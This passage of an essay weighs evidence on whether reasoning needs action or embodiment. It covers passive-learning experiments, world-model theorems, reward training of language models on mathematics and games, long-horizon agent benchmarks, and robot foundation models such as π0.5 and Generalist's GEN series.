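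The agents could also adapt their experiments. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in that round, and the agents learned to test only those five, even when that set had never appeared in training. Variety in the training records mattered too. The main experiment allowed 1,277 patterns of cause and effect. With 428 patterns the agents did less well on new ones, and with 195 they did poorly.

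Ma and Narayanan argued that a program needs interaction to generalise beyond its training. Lampinen and colleagues' agents learned without interaction, yet handled a causal link that their training had excluded. But another of Lampinen and colleagues' results supports part of Ma and Narayanan's claim. When the researchers removed the experimenting phase, performance fell sharply, and letting the agents watch the variables instead of changing them recovered only a little of the loss. Agents that had learned passively how to investigate still had to act to investigate a new system.

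Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text, showed some of the same ability. In each game, one feature (colour, shape or texture) determined the reward, and the model could find out which by changing an object and seeing whether the change earned a reward. The prompt contained four example games in which only two of the features determined the reward. The model could then play games in which the third feature did, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had picked the best of ten prompts, so this is evidence only of what the model could do with good instructions.

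All these learners had a competent experimenter to copy, and the systems were tiny. Somebody still had to work out that testing one variable at a time is a good idea. Language models draw on the work of scientists over a few centuries and of programmers who have posted accounts of finding bugs.

### A passive twin

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) reports a much worse result for passive learning, using a machine version of the kitten carousel. The experiment paired two copies of a program that learns to play Atari video games. One chose the moves. The other learned by the same method from the same experience in the same order, but played only in tests. Across 57 games, the passive copy generally failed to learn properly from data that had been good enough for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two copies rated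 different moves as best in more than 75 percent of situations on average.

The passive twin seems to have done worse because it misjudged moves that the active twin rarely made. Both twins learn to estimate how many points each possible move will eventually bring. When the active twin overrates a bad move, it tries the move, does badly and lowers its estimate. The passive twin can't test a move it overrates, and the records contain few examples that could correct the error. The passive twin did relatively better when the researchers made the active one play more random moves, which fits this explanation.

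In a harsher version, Ostrovski and colleagues copied a trained player exactly. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on those games. In all but the easiest games, the copy quickly got worse, even though it had started out as good as the original and was training on games played in its own style.

Lampinen and colleagues' agents most likely succeeded where these failed because they only had to copy an expert's moves and never had to judge a move the expert didn't make. A language model in pretraining also learns by copying. If this explanation is right, a passive learner can do well while it imitates good examples, and is most likely to go wrong when it has to evaluate an option that nobody in its data has tried. A larger and more varied dataset reduces the problem. Ostrovski and colleagues found that a bigger store of past games helped somewhat, though mostly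 by delaying the passive twin's decline.

### Simulated rooms and a robot arm

Acting also changes what a learner sees. In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents to follow instructions such as "put the picture frame on the bed". The agents practised lifting ten objects but putting only three of them on the bed. The test was to put the other seven there.

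| What the agent saw | Success with the seven objects |
|---|---|
| A whole grid from above | 40% |
| Part of the grid, centred on the agent | 60% |
| A three-dimensional room in first person | 63% |

All three kinds of agent acted, so acting can't explain the difference. Most of the gain came from a view that moved with the agent, which an engineer could also supply by cropping a video.

Another experiment by Hill and colleagues did compare acting with looking. One agent learned to walk up to "a red ball" or some other object, while a network of nearly the same design learned to identify from a single picture whether the object was on the left or the right. On new combinations of colour and shape, the agent was correct every time and the other network 80 percent of the time. But the agent had seen every object from many distances and angles. They compare the benefit of these varied views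 to that of data augmentation, the common practice of training a network on altered copies of its pictures. To find out whether walking itself helped, researchers would have to train a third network on recordings of the agent's walks.

Language models can receive such recordings as text. In *Language Models Meet World Models*, Xiang, Tao and colleagues (2023) collected experience in VirtualHome, a simulated household where characters can pick up apples and turn on televisions. They used a search program to find plans for chores and had other characters wander and act at random. They then turned the results into written exercises, such as listing the rooms through which several characters had carried an apple, and trained language models on them.

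One of these models, GPT-J, has 6 billion weights. Its score for tracking objects rose from 33.9 to 98.7, compared with 59.5 for ChatGPT at the time. Its accuracy at counting the objects in a place rose from 30 to 67 percent. It also improved on most of a separate set of reasoning questions about where people and things are, and became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

Xiang and colleagues attribute the original weakness to a lack of embodied experience, but GPT-J never acted in the household. It was trained on text about what a search program and some aimless characters did there. It is also unclear how much the household contributed, because a short program could write stories about Tom, Mary and an apple without simulating a kitchen. In one test, a smaller model even got better at counting when the researchers left out the counting exercises. The experiment supports the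 view that text about the right things can teach a model to keep track of objects, an ability Piaget thought infants get by handling them.

In *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning* (2024), Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues trained a network to connect short sentences with what a physical robot arm's camera saw and how its joints moved. Five block colours and eight actions, such as "grasp", "move left" and "put on blue", made 40 combinations. The network trained on some of these and then had to work out the rest. For example, it might have learned to put a red block on a blue one and to grasp a green block, but not to put green on blue.

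The network made smaller errors on new combinations when there were more colours and actions to learn from, even though the share of combinations it trained on stayed at roughly 80 percent. When it trained on only 40 percent, it did poorly regardless of the number of colours and actions. Its internal vectors for sentences also came to reflect the movements, with stacking actions close together and apart from pushing ones. A child similarly has to understand far more sentences than anyone could act out for it, and these results suggest how experience of some combinations could extend to others.

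However, the network learned from recordings of the arm and did not choose its own experience. The researchers judged it by the images and joint movements it predicted, without having the arm carry them out. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues warn that an error of a single pixel could put the real gripper several centimetres off. When they removed both the network's visual attention and memory, its visual errors on new combinations nearly quadrupled, but they did not test it without movement data. So movement can help to organise a small language, but the study doesn't show that the language would have been worse organised without it.

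### What a capable agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its surroundings respond to its actions, whether or not anyone designed it to. This limits how far robots can follow Rodney Brooks's proposal to use the world as its own model instead of storing one.

The proof shows how to recover this knowledge from the agent's choices. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70 percent of pushes. Someone asks the agent to choose between two goals for the next 100 pushes, that the door opens more than 50 times or that it opens at most 50 times. A capable agent picks the first goal. If the number is 90 instead of 50, it picks the second. By trying different numbers, the questioner finds that the agent switches at about 70, which reveals the door's probability of opening.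 Repeating this for every situation and action gives a complete table of how likely each outcome is.

The error in each recovered probability is at most

$$|\hat{P}-P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $P$ is the true probability and $\hat{P}$ the recovered one. The number $n$ is the length of the longest sequence of sub-goals that the agent can handle, and $\delta$ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible agent's. If $P$ is 0.5 and the agent is perfect at sequences of 51 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.1. For sequences of 201, it is at most 0.05. So an agent that can carry out longer plans must have a more accurate model. An agent that cares only about the next step needs no model at all, which Richens and colleagues also prove.

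This supports LeCun's view that a general planner needs a world model, but it doesn't support the view that the planner must have acted to get one. The theorem covers any sufficiently capable agent, however it was trained, including one that learned from books. Richens and colleagues checked their method on an agent that had learned from a record of random moves. The theorem shows that the information is in the agent, but not that the agent uses its model when it plans.

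It also permits some ignorance about causes. If two things change at the same moment, an agent can be perfect at reaching its goals without knowing which causes the other. In the room with the lamp and the fan, suppose the agent can work only the timer. It can then make the room bright or breezy on request, and whether there is a light sensor doesn't affect its success. But if somebody unplugged the lamp, the agent would need to know whether there is a sensor. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent has to learn causal structure to cope with a wide enough range of such changes.

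The theorem assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about its surroundings, which is hardly true of a chatbot. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

### Practice at mathematics and games

Silver and Sutton count writing a proof as an action too, if a checker responds to it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows how much such practice can achieve. Its developers used rewards to train it to reason, without first showing it worked examples. Its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). But its reasoning was hard to read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that it mixed languages, and the developers later added examples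 of reasoning that people could follow.

Researchers disagree about whether such a model learns to reason or only learns to use reasoning it had already picked up from text. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after reward training and found that they could already produce the same chains of reasoning before it. The training made successful chains more common but often narrowed the range of problems a model could solve at all. Copying a stronger model, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning. If this is right, models get their reasoning from reading, and acting teaches them which parts of it work. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that reward training can take a model beyond what it could do before if the training follows a suitable curriculum.

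Games are a better test of whether acting teaches something general, because a player's moves change what happens next. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), training a model with rewards on simple games improved its performance on mathematics by 12.3 percent, while training it to imitate examples from games lowered that performance by 1.9 percent. This is close to a comparison between playing and watching, but it may exaggerate what playing adds, because training a model to imitate narrow examples can damage its other abilities.

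*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) turned hundreds of games into grids of typed characters, with a key explaining each character. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion weights on 100 of these games, for about 100,000 rounds in total. It then solved 63.5 percent of a set of reasoning problems from outside the games, more than the original model or versions trained on mathematics or programming instead. The problems came from Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles that may have more in common with games than with ordinary mathematics.

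Other results on transfer are uneven. *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) trained a model on seven logic games and raised its average mathematics score from 44.5 to 48.2 percent. Practice on zebra puzzles alone, in which the player works out who lives in which house, slightly lowered the score. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports a much larger gain. After training on puzzles and no mathematics, a model solved 36 percent of a set of very hard mathematics problems in at least one of 32 attempts, up from 16 percent. That training included worked examples as well as rewards, so practice may not explain the whole gain.

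None of these models needed a body, and in one test pictures worked less well than typed characters. Creus Castanyer and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol play Craftax, a game of exploration and survival, from three kinds of input. It earned 11.4 percent of the possible reward from a grid of typed characters, 3.7 percent from pictures and 0.3 percent from the game's own written descriptions. Those are averages of only five games each, but the gaps are wide. The model benefited from seeing where things were in relation to each other, which the grid conveyed better than the pictures did.

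### Twelve hours with a computer

Models that work as agents can now learn from tasks much longer than a round of Snake. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, gave five leading models 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games, with at least 12 hours for each. Human experts had spent an average of 57 hours on each task. The agents could run unlimited tests of their own and submit work to a separate judge, which returned a score or comments. In total, they worked for about 38,000 hours.

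On average, an agent's best score after time $t$ closely followed

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling that the score approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time taken to get halfway there, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the score climbs. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, reached 39.0 points after two hours and 51.3 after twelve. Single tasks were much less orderly. In one, an agent had to reconstruct the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted 224 attempts, of which only 27 made a noticeable improvement, and its score rose in jumps from 42.8 to 67.0.

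An agent's best score can rise with more attempts even if it learns nothing. The Seed team therefore compared two ways for Claude Opus 4.8 to use the same 12 hours on 17 tasks. It scored 43.0 when it worked continuously, and 36.1 when it started afresh every two hours and only the best of the six results counted. The 6.9-point difference came from what the agent had learned along the way.

Newer models also learn faster. On 18 tasks where the models' first attempts were about equally good, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, improved roughly eight times as much over two hours as GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025. The team estimates that this gain has doubled about every three months across leading models. The newer models had more training, which apparently made them better at learning from what they tried.

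Lampinen and colleagues found this pattern on a small scale. An agent starts with a general ability to investigate, gained mostly from text and earlier practice, and then has to act to get information about the specific problem. Its weights don't change during a run, so that information stays in its files and the text still in its context.

### Piaget's cycle in software

Piaget's infants do something, notice the result and do it again with a variation. An agent that edits a program, runs the tests and edits again goes through a similar cycle. If that cycle is why action matters for thinking, the leading models have had a lot of it, and R1-Zero's improvement is evidence that Piaget was right about its value.

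But Piaget thought that the cycle comes before language and creates the concepts that words later name. The models read first and practise afterwards. Before it had read anything, a network with random weights would almost never produce a correct proof by chance, so it would earn almost no rewards to learn from. Text gives these systems the starting point that Piaget thought infants build with their hands and eyes.

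An advocate of embodiment could object that software is an unusually easy place to learn by doing. Tests return a clear result within seconds, and an agent can undo nearly any mistake. A baby who drops a cup of milk gets no score and can't undo the spill, but sees, hears and feels the result without anyone having written a test. EdgeBench also leaves out tasks whose main difficulty is visual. So practice with software may well fail to teach a machine how to handle cups. But gaps like this in what it can do are not a reason to doubt that it is thinking when it repairs a program.

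The developmental argument can be kept without requiring a body or Piaget's order if it claims only that a thinker has to be able to try things out. The evidence for this claim is good when the thinker faces something that nobody has described. It is weaker for the growth of reasoning, since the models had already learned a good deal from text before they practised. Trying things out requires access to the thing in question, but not necessarily hands. A program connected to the lamp's switch could discover the hidden timer by itself. Without a connection, it could ask someone in the room to press the switch, as long as it could identify that as the thing to ask.

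## What robots gain from language models, and language models from robots

Language models were passing bar exams while robots still struggled to fold laundry, and many of today's robots run on models that learned from text and pictures before they controlled anything. If reasoning had to be built on learning to sense and move, we would expect the opposite order, with engineers building skilful robots first and getting reasoning out of them later.

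Machine learning systems might have learned language before movement only because text was easier to get. But engineers now often train a single network on both, so we can check whether each helps the other. If reasoning develops from sensing and moving, a language model that learns to control a robot should become better at reasoning.

### From language model to robot controller

A vision-language-action model is a multimodal model that engineers have trained further to output robot movements. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe one that the American company Physical Intelligence built to tidy homes. The method goes roughly like this:

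1. The engineers start with a vision-language model that has already trained on text and pictures from the web.
2. People steer robots through chores by remote control. Software records the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and its movements, along with a written instruction such as "put the dishes in the sink".
3. Software compresses each short stretch of movement into tokens, and the model learns to predict these as it once learned to predict words.
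4. The engineers add an "action expert", a smaller set of weights that outputs movements as continuous numbers, because producing tokens one at a time is slow for a robot that has to keep moving.
5. In use, the model takes in the camera images, outputs the next step in words ("pick up the plate"), and then produces the movements for that step.

The loss in step 3 is

$$L = -\log \pi(a \mid o, \ell)$$

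where $a$ is the movement in the recording, $o$ is what the cameras and joint sensors registered, $\ell$ is the instruction, and $\pi$ is the probability the model gave to that movement. This is the loss from pretraining on text, with a movement in place of the next word. The model learns by imitation and doesn't have to try anything out.

The action expert learns by removing noise. Suppose the right value for one joint is 0.6, and the training program draws the random number −0.2. It mixes a quarter of the right value with three quarters of the random one, which gives 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × (−0.2) = 0. The expert receives this 0 along with the images and the instruction, and learns to predict the difference of 0.8 between the random value and the right one. After training, it turns random numbers into a movement in ten small corrections. π0.5 does this for 18 or 19 numbers at once, covering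 two arms, two grippers, a wheeled base and a torso that moves up and down.

### What reading adds to a robot

Google built two early models of this kind in 2023. PaLM-E took in images and robot data and produced plans in words. It did much better at robot tasks when its training also included ordinary pictures and text. RT-2 produced the movements themselves. In situations that its robot recordings didn't cover, it succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for an earlier robot model that had not started from a vision-language model. When asked to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur. But its developers found that the web data had not given it any new movements and had only let it apply the ones in its recordings to more things.

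Later experiments found a similar division. Physical Intelligence had only about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing chores to train its model π0.5. In the first phase of training, 97.6 percent of the examples came from other sources, such as arms fixed to tables, laboratory tasks, and captioned pictures. The trained model could put dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket in three homes absent from its training data.

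Black and colleagues then trained versions with one kind of data left out. Without the web data, the robot did its chores about as well as before, but it was significantly worse at picking out unfamiliar kinds of object and at choosing the next step. Without the recordings from other robots, it was much worse at the chores too. The web data seems to have taught π0.5 what things are and what people do with them, while its manual skill came from robots, including robots with quite different bodies. (Even the version without web data had started as a vision-language model, so the comparison understates what the web contributed.)

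General knowledge was not enough to direct the robot well. When Black and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the steps, the robot did worse than with any other method they tried, even though they had given GPT-4 a list of the usual steps. π0.5 did better when it chose its own steps than when a human expert chose them, most likely because it had learned which commands it could carry out.

A model that answers questions about physical scenes well won't necessarily control a robot well either. *VLM4VLA* (2026) turned many vision-language models into robot controllers in the same way, adding less than one percent new weights to each, so that differences in control would come from the original models. According to *RoboAlign* (2026), that study found no consistent link between a model's skill at reasoning about physical tasks and its success at performing them. In *RoboAlign*'s own comparison, RoboBrain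 2.0 had the highest reasoning scores but made the worst controller.

Training on movement data alone also has problems. *VLAFlow* (2026) compared ways of training models on about 5,000 hours of recordings from different robots. Training only on movements sometimes made a model worse at later tasks. The results were steadiest when the model also had to describe each action in words and predict the vectors for a future camera image. Language apparently helps a model find what robots with different joints and controls have in common, and predicting a summary of a future image, as LeCun recommends, helps too.

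### Language models in charge of a robot

A language model can also control a robot without any training on robot movements. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 did so by writing code. Spinelli and Martins (2026), in *Embodied GPT-5.1*, instead let GPT-5.1 drive a small two-wheeled robot one move at a time. After each move, the model received a new picture from the robot's camera, along with all earlier pictures and its own notes, and chose to advance, reverse or turn.

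The robot had to find a toy penguin and touch it, and it succeeded in four of five trials. In the fifth, it got stuck against a table leg, which it could not feel. When GPT-5.1 had to knock the penguin over, it succeeded twice, once reached the toy but didn't topple it, and twice failed to find it.

In one run, GPT-5.1 drove the robot so far forward that the toy penguin disappeared from view. It wrote that the toy must now be off to the left, turned the robot that way and found it. It had kept track of a hidden object and predicted how the robot's movement would change the view, abilities that Piaget thought infants learn by acting. But it soon lost the penguin again and set off towards a different one in the background. In a trial where the task was to knock the toy down, it hit the toy, reversed to see whether it had fallen, and hit it again.

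This suggests that a controller doesn't need previous experience of having a body. But the experiment was small, and Spinelli and Martins didn't compare GPT-5.1 with a simple program that turns until it detects a penguin and then drives at it. They also assume that GPT-5.1 had no training in simulated surroundings, which outsiders can't check. The notes may also have helped, because once the model has written "ahead-left", keeping track of the penguin is partly a text problem, like keeping track of water in jugs.

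By late 2026, language models were also helping to engineer robots. *I changed my mind about world models* (Lorica, 2026) describes a system from the roboticist Ken Goldberg's group in which coding agents assemble a robot's program from ready-made parts for seeing, grasping and planning movements. The agents test the program in simulation and repair whatever fails. On one benchmark, the resulting program performed nearly as well as one written by human experts. In another project, a model watched a short video of a robot wiping ink off a metal bar and built a simulation of the scene. In one of the real trials that followed, the robot pushed the bar over, because nobody can reliably tell the bar's weight from such a video. This is the same problem as the two sealed boxes, and the robot could have solved it by pushing the bar gently first.

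### What robot training does to a language model

Training a language model to control a robot usually damages the model's existing abilities. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Actions as Language* that learning to produce movements often weakens a model's reasoning and its understanding of images. More than a year later, *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) still describes robot training as largely erasing a model's original abilities with images and language.

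Hancock and colleagues argue that models forget earlier abilities when trained on robot recordings because the recordings look nothing like the web data the models first learned from. Training on them therefore changes the weights a lot. When the researchers rewrote the movements as plain-language descriptions, the model could learn them with only slight changes to its weights, and it avoided the forgetting. The forgetting would be surprising if moving and reasoning drew on the same foundation, but it seems to come from the form of the data more than from any conflict between moving and thinking.

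Other remedies protect the original weights more directly. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) blocks the action expert's errors from changing the rest of the network, because the expert starts with random weights and its early errors carry little useful information. Robots trained with this protection, or with web data mixed into the training, were more likely to attempt the task they were told to do. Some developers freeze the vision-language model altogether, though *VLAFlow* found that this wastes some of what the robot data could teach. *Bring Back Language to Actions* combines the weights of the robot controller with those of the original model after training.

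Larger models may also forget less. When Google trained PaLM-E on images and robot data, the smallest version lost 87 percent of its score on language generation tasks, while the largest, with 562 billion weights, lost about 4 percent. Most robot models are far smaller, so their size could explain some of the forgetting.

These remedies are meant to preserve abilities a model already had. A gain in general reasoning would be much stronger evidence for the view that thinking grows out of action, but the improvements so far are on tasks close to the training. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model it tuned for reasoning about physical scenes, beat the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash on tasks such as reading instruments. This is useful for a robot, but it is weak evidence about whether the tuning would help with algebra or law.

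An advocate of embodiment can fairly object that these models had nothing like a childhood, since they imitated recordings of chores, mostly for a short time and after their reasoning had formed. A better test would repeat the comparison between images and filler, with long robot practice in place of the images. Since images helped with written questions about space but not with logic, robot practice might well do the same.

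Robotics has also given language models a method for handling images. Generalist, a robotics company, points out that one of the first multimodal language models came out of a robotics project and was later evaluated on medical tests. Its designers needed a way to put images and words into one sequence, and their method proved useful outside robotics.

### Starting with physical experience

Generalist has also gone furthest with the opposite approach. Its founders helped invent vision-language-action models, but the company now trains about 99 percent of its models' weights from scratch on physical data. It calls training on pictures and text a "helpful crutch" for a field that had too little data of its own. This is the closest anyone has come to training a large neural network in the order Piaget described, with sensing and movement first.

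The company's first such model, from November 2025, trained on 270,000 hours of people and machines handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that its error at predicting the next movement in a new task fell steadily as the amount of pretraining data $D$ grew:

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

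The constants $D_c$ and $\alpha$ depend on the task. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, each tenfold increase in data would cut the remaining error by about 21 percent. Models with a billion weights soon stopped improving, while those with six or seven billion kept improving. Generalist connects this with Moravec's paradox and suggests that physical common sense may need a larger network than abstract reasoning does.

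GEN-1 followed in April 2026, with half a million hours of data. Generalist collected it with cheap devices that people wore as they worked, and used no robot data at all in pretraining. About an hour of robot data was then enough to teach GEN-1 each of these tasks:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
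| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

General experience of handling things helps a lot in learning to handle something new. We can't tell from the table whether this start is better than starting from a language model, because all three columns are Generalist's own systems.

The August 2026 model is more relevant to thinking. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a robot that can attempt a new task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without changing its weights. It succeeded 59 percent of the time across ten simple tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. After ten small adjustments to the weights, based on five minutes of data for each task, its success rate rose to 83 percent.

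GEN-1.5 also did things that nobody had shown it. After brief training on sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, it used a banana as a brush, and when given a dustpan, it used it to lift the block and tip it into the bowl. When a sheet of paper covered the bowl, it sometimes removed the paper, put the block in and replaced the paper. This is a small piece of planning, much like when Piaget's infants pushed a cushion aside to get a toy.

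So physical data can apparently produce some of the abilities of Piaget's sensorimotor stage. Whether the later stages would follow is unknown, because Generalist has reported only robot tasks. GEN-1.5 also doesn't show what physical data can do without language, since it accepts instructions in language. Most of its experience came from recordings of actions that other people chose, such as peeling a potato. V-JEPA 2 also learned from recordings. Generalist's models learn human skills from recorded movements, as language models learn human knowledge from text.

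Generalist believes that only experience of the physical world will let the knowledge on Wikipedia "finally make sense" to a machine. The company could test this by teaching both GEN-1.5 and a network of the same design with random starting weights to read. If GEN-1.5 learned to reason from tens of millions of words, as children do, while the other network needed trillions, that would be the best evidence yet for Piaget's order, in which thinking develops out of sensing and moving.

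### Robots in late 2026

Robots have improved quickly, though from a low level. With Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, a humanoid robot can walk to a table, pick up a watering can, carry it to a shelf and put it in the right bin. Parada (2026) says in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that a smaller version of the model can learn to control a new two-armed robot from fewer than 200 examples. The earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 could already transfer movements from one kind of robot to another, according to Google DeepMind (2025). If a skill can transfer between such different bodies, it can't depend very much on the details of any one body.

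Robotic fingers remain difficult to control. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (2026) gives success rates of 92 percent for unscrewing a light bulb, 44 percent for tying a rubbish bag and 40 percent for sealing a ziplock bag. A robot with simple two-fingered grippers managed precise insertion 89.6 percent of the time, according to eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*. In July, Google DeepMind described human-level dexterity as a goal. Its *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, about the model it released in November, says the new system "unlocks" this dexterity but gives no success rates.

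In August, at the World Robot Conference in Beijing, Zhang Jianzhong, who runs a company that makes the chips such models train on, said that the models behind robots were "at least five years behind" language models. Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026) attributes the estimate to experts in its headline, but the figure is Zhang's. It seems about right. Generalist compares GEN-1.5's ability to learn from one example with that of GPT-3, which came out in 2020, implying a gap of about six years.

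### Too little data or the wrong order

Zhang attributes the gap to data, since language models could draw on everything people had already written, while somebody has to collect physical data from scratch. Most robot models also have only about seven billion weights. Two results support the data explanation. Generalist's models improved steadily with more data, and π0.5 did better in new homes the more homes it had trained in.

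But a shortage of hours can't be the whole problem. Half a million hours is about 31 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, and a four-year-old can do many things with its hands that GEN-1.5 can't. Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, told reporters that robots learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes. Gordon Cheng of the Technical University of Munich thinks robots could manage with much less data if they worked out the purpose of an action instead of copying it. For this reason, his team has had robots watch people slice bread and sort oranges, according to Yicai Global.

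Rodney Brooks, who once wanted engineers to build robotic insects before anything that reasoned, thinks the data is of the wrong kind. He is now one of the best-known critics of humanoid robots, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that he calls the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking". In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that companies are trying to teach robots to use their hands mainly by showing them videos, though human dexterity depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of the most sensitive kinds. In an experiment Brooks describes, a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to pick up and light a match, despite being able to see it. Engineers had been recording sound and images for decades before neural networks learned from them, but they have no comparable experience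 of recording touch.

The low scores for tying and sealing bags fit this argument, since a bag gives way under the fingers and hides much of what they are doing. The scores also fit the simpler explanation that a hand with 22 joints is harder to control than a gripper. GEN-1's success at folding boxes shows that robots can get further than Brooks's title might suggest, at least with simple tasks. Brooks's argument is about dexterity, though, and a mathematician whose fingers were too numb to light a match quickly could still finish a proof.

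The other possibility is that engineers have been teaching machines in the wrong order by starting with language. If a language model is a bad starting point for a robot, robots that start with physical data should do better than those that start with language, given the same amount of physical data. But when robot data was scarce, a version of RT-2 that started from random weights did very poorly. Generalist's success suggests that the head start from language matters less as physical data becomes plentiful, which is what we would expect if language had been filling in for missing data. And if the order were wrong for reasoning, language models should have got stuck at reasoning, but robots are the ones lagging behind.

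Robots also can't practise as quickly as language models. Lorica reports that agents at Ambi Robotics reviewed 500 events from its package-sorting robots and devised three possible fixes in about ten hours. The company then had to test the fixes in real warehouses for ten days, and found that two made the robots slower.
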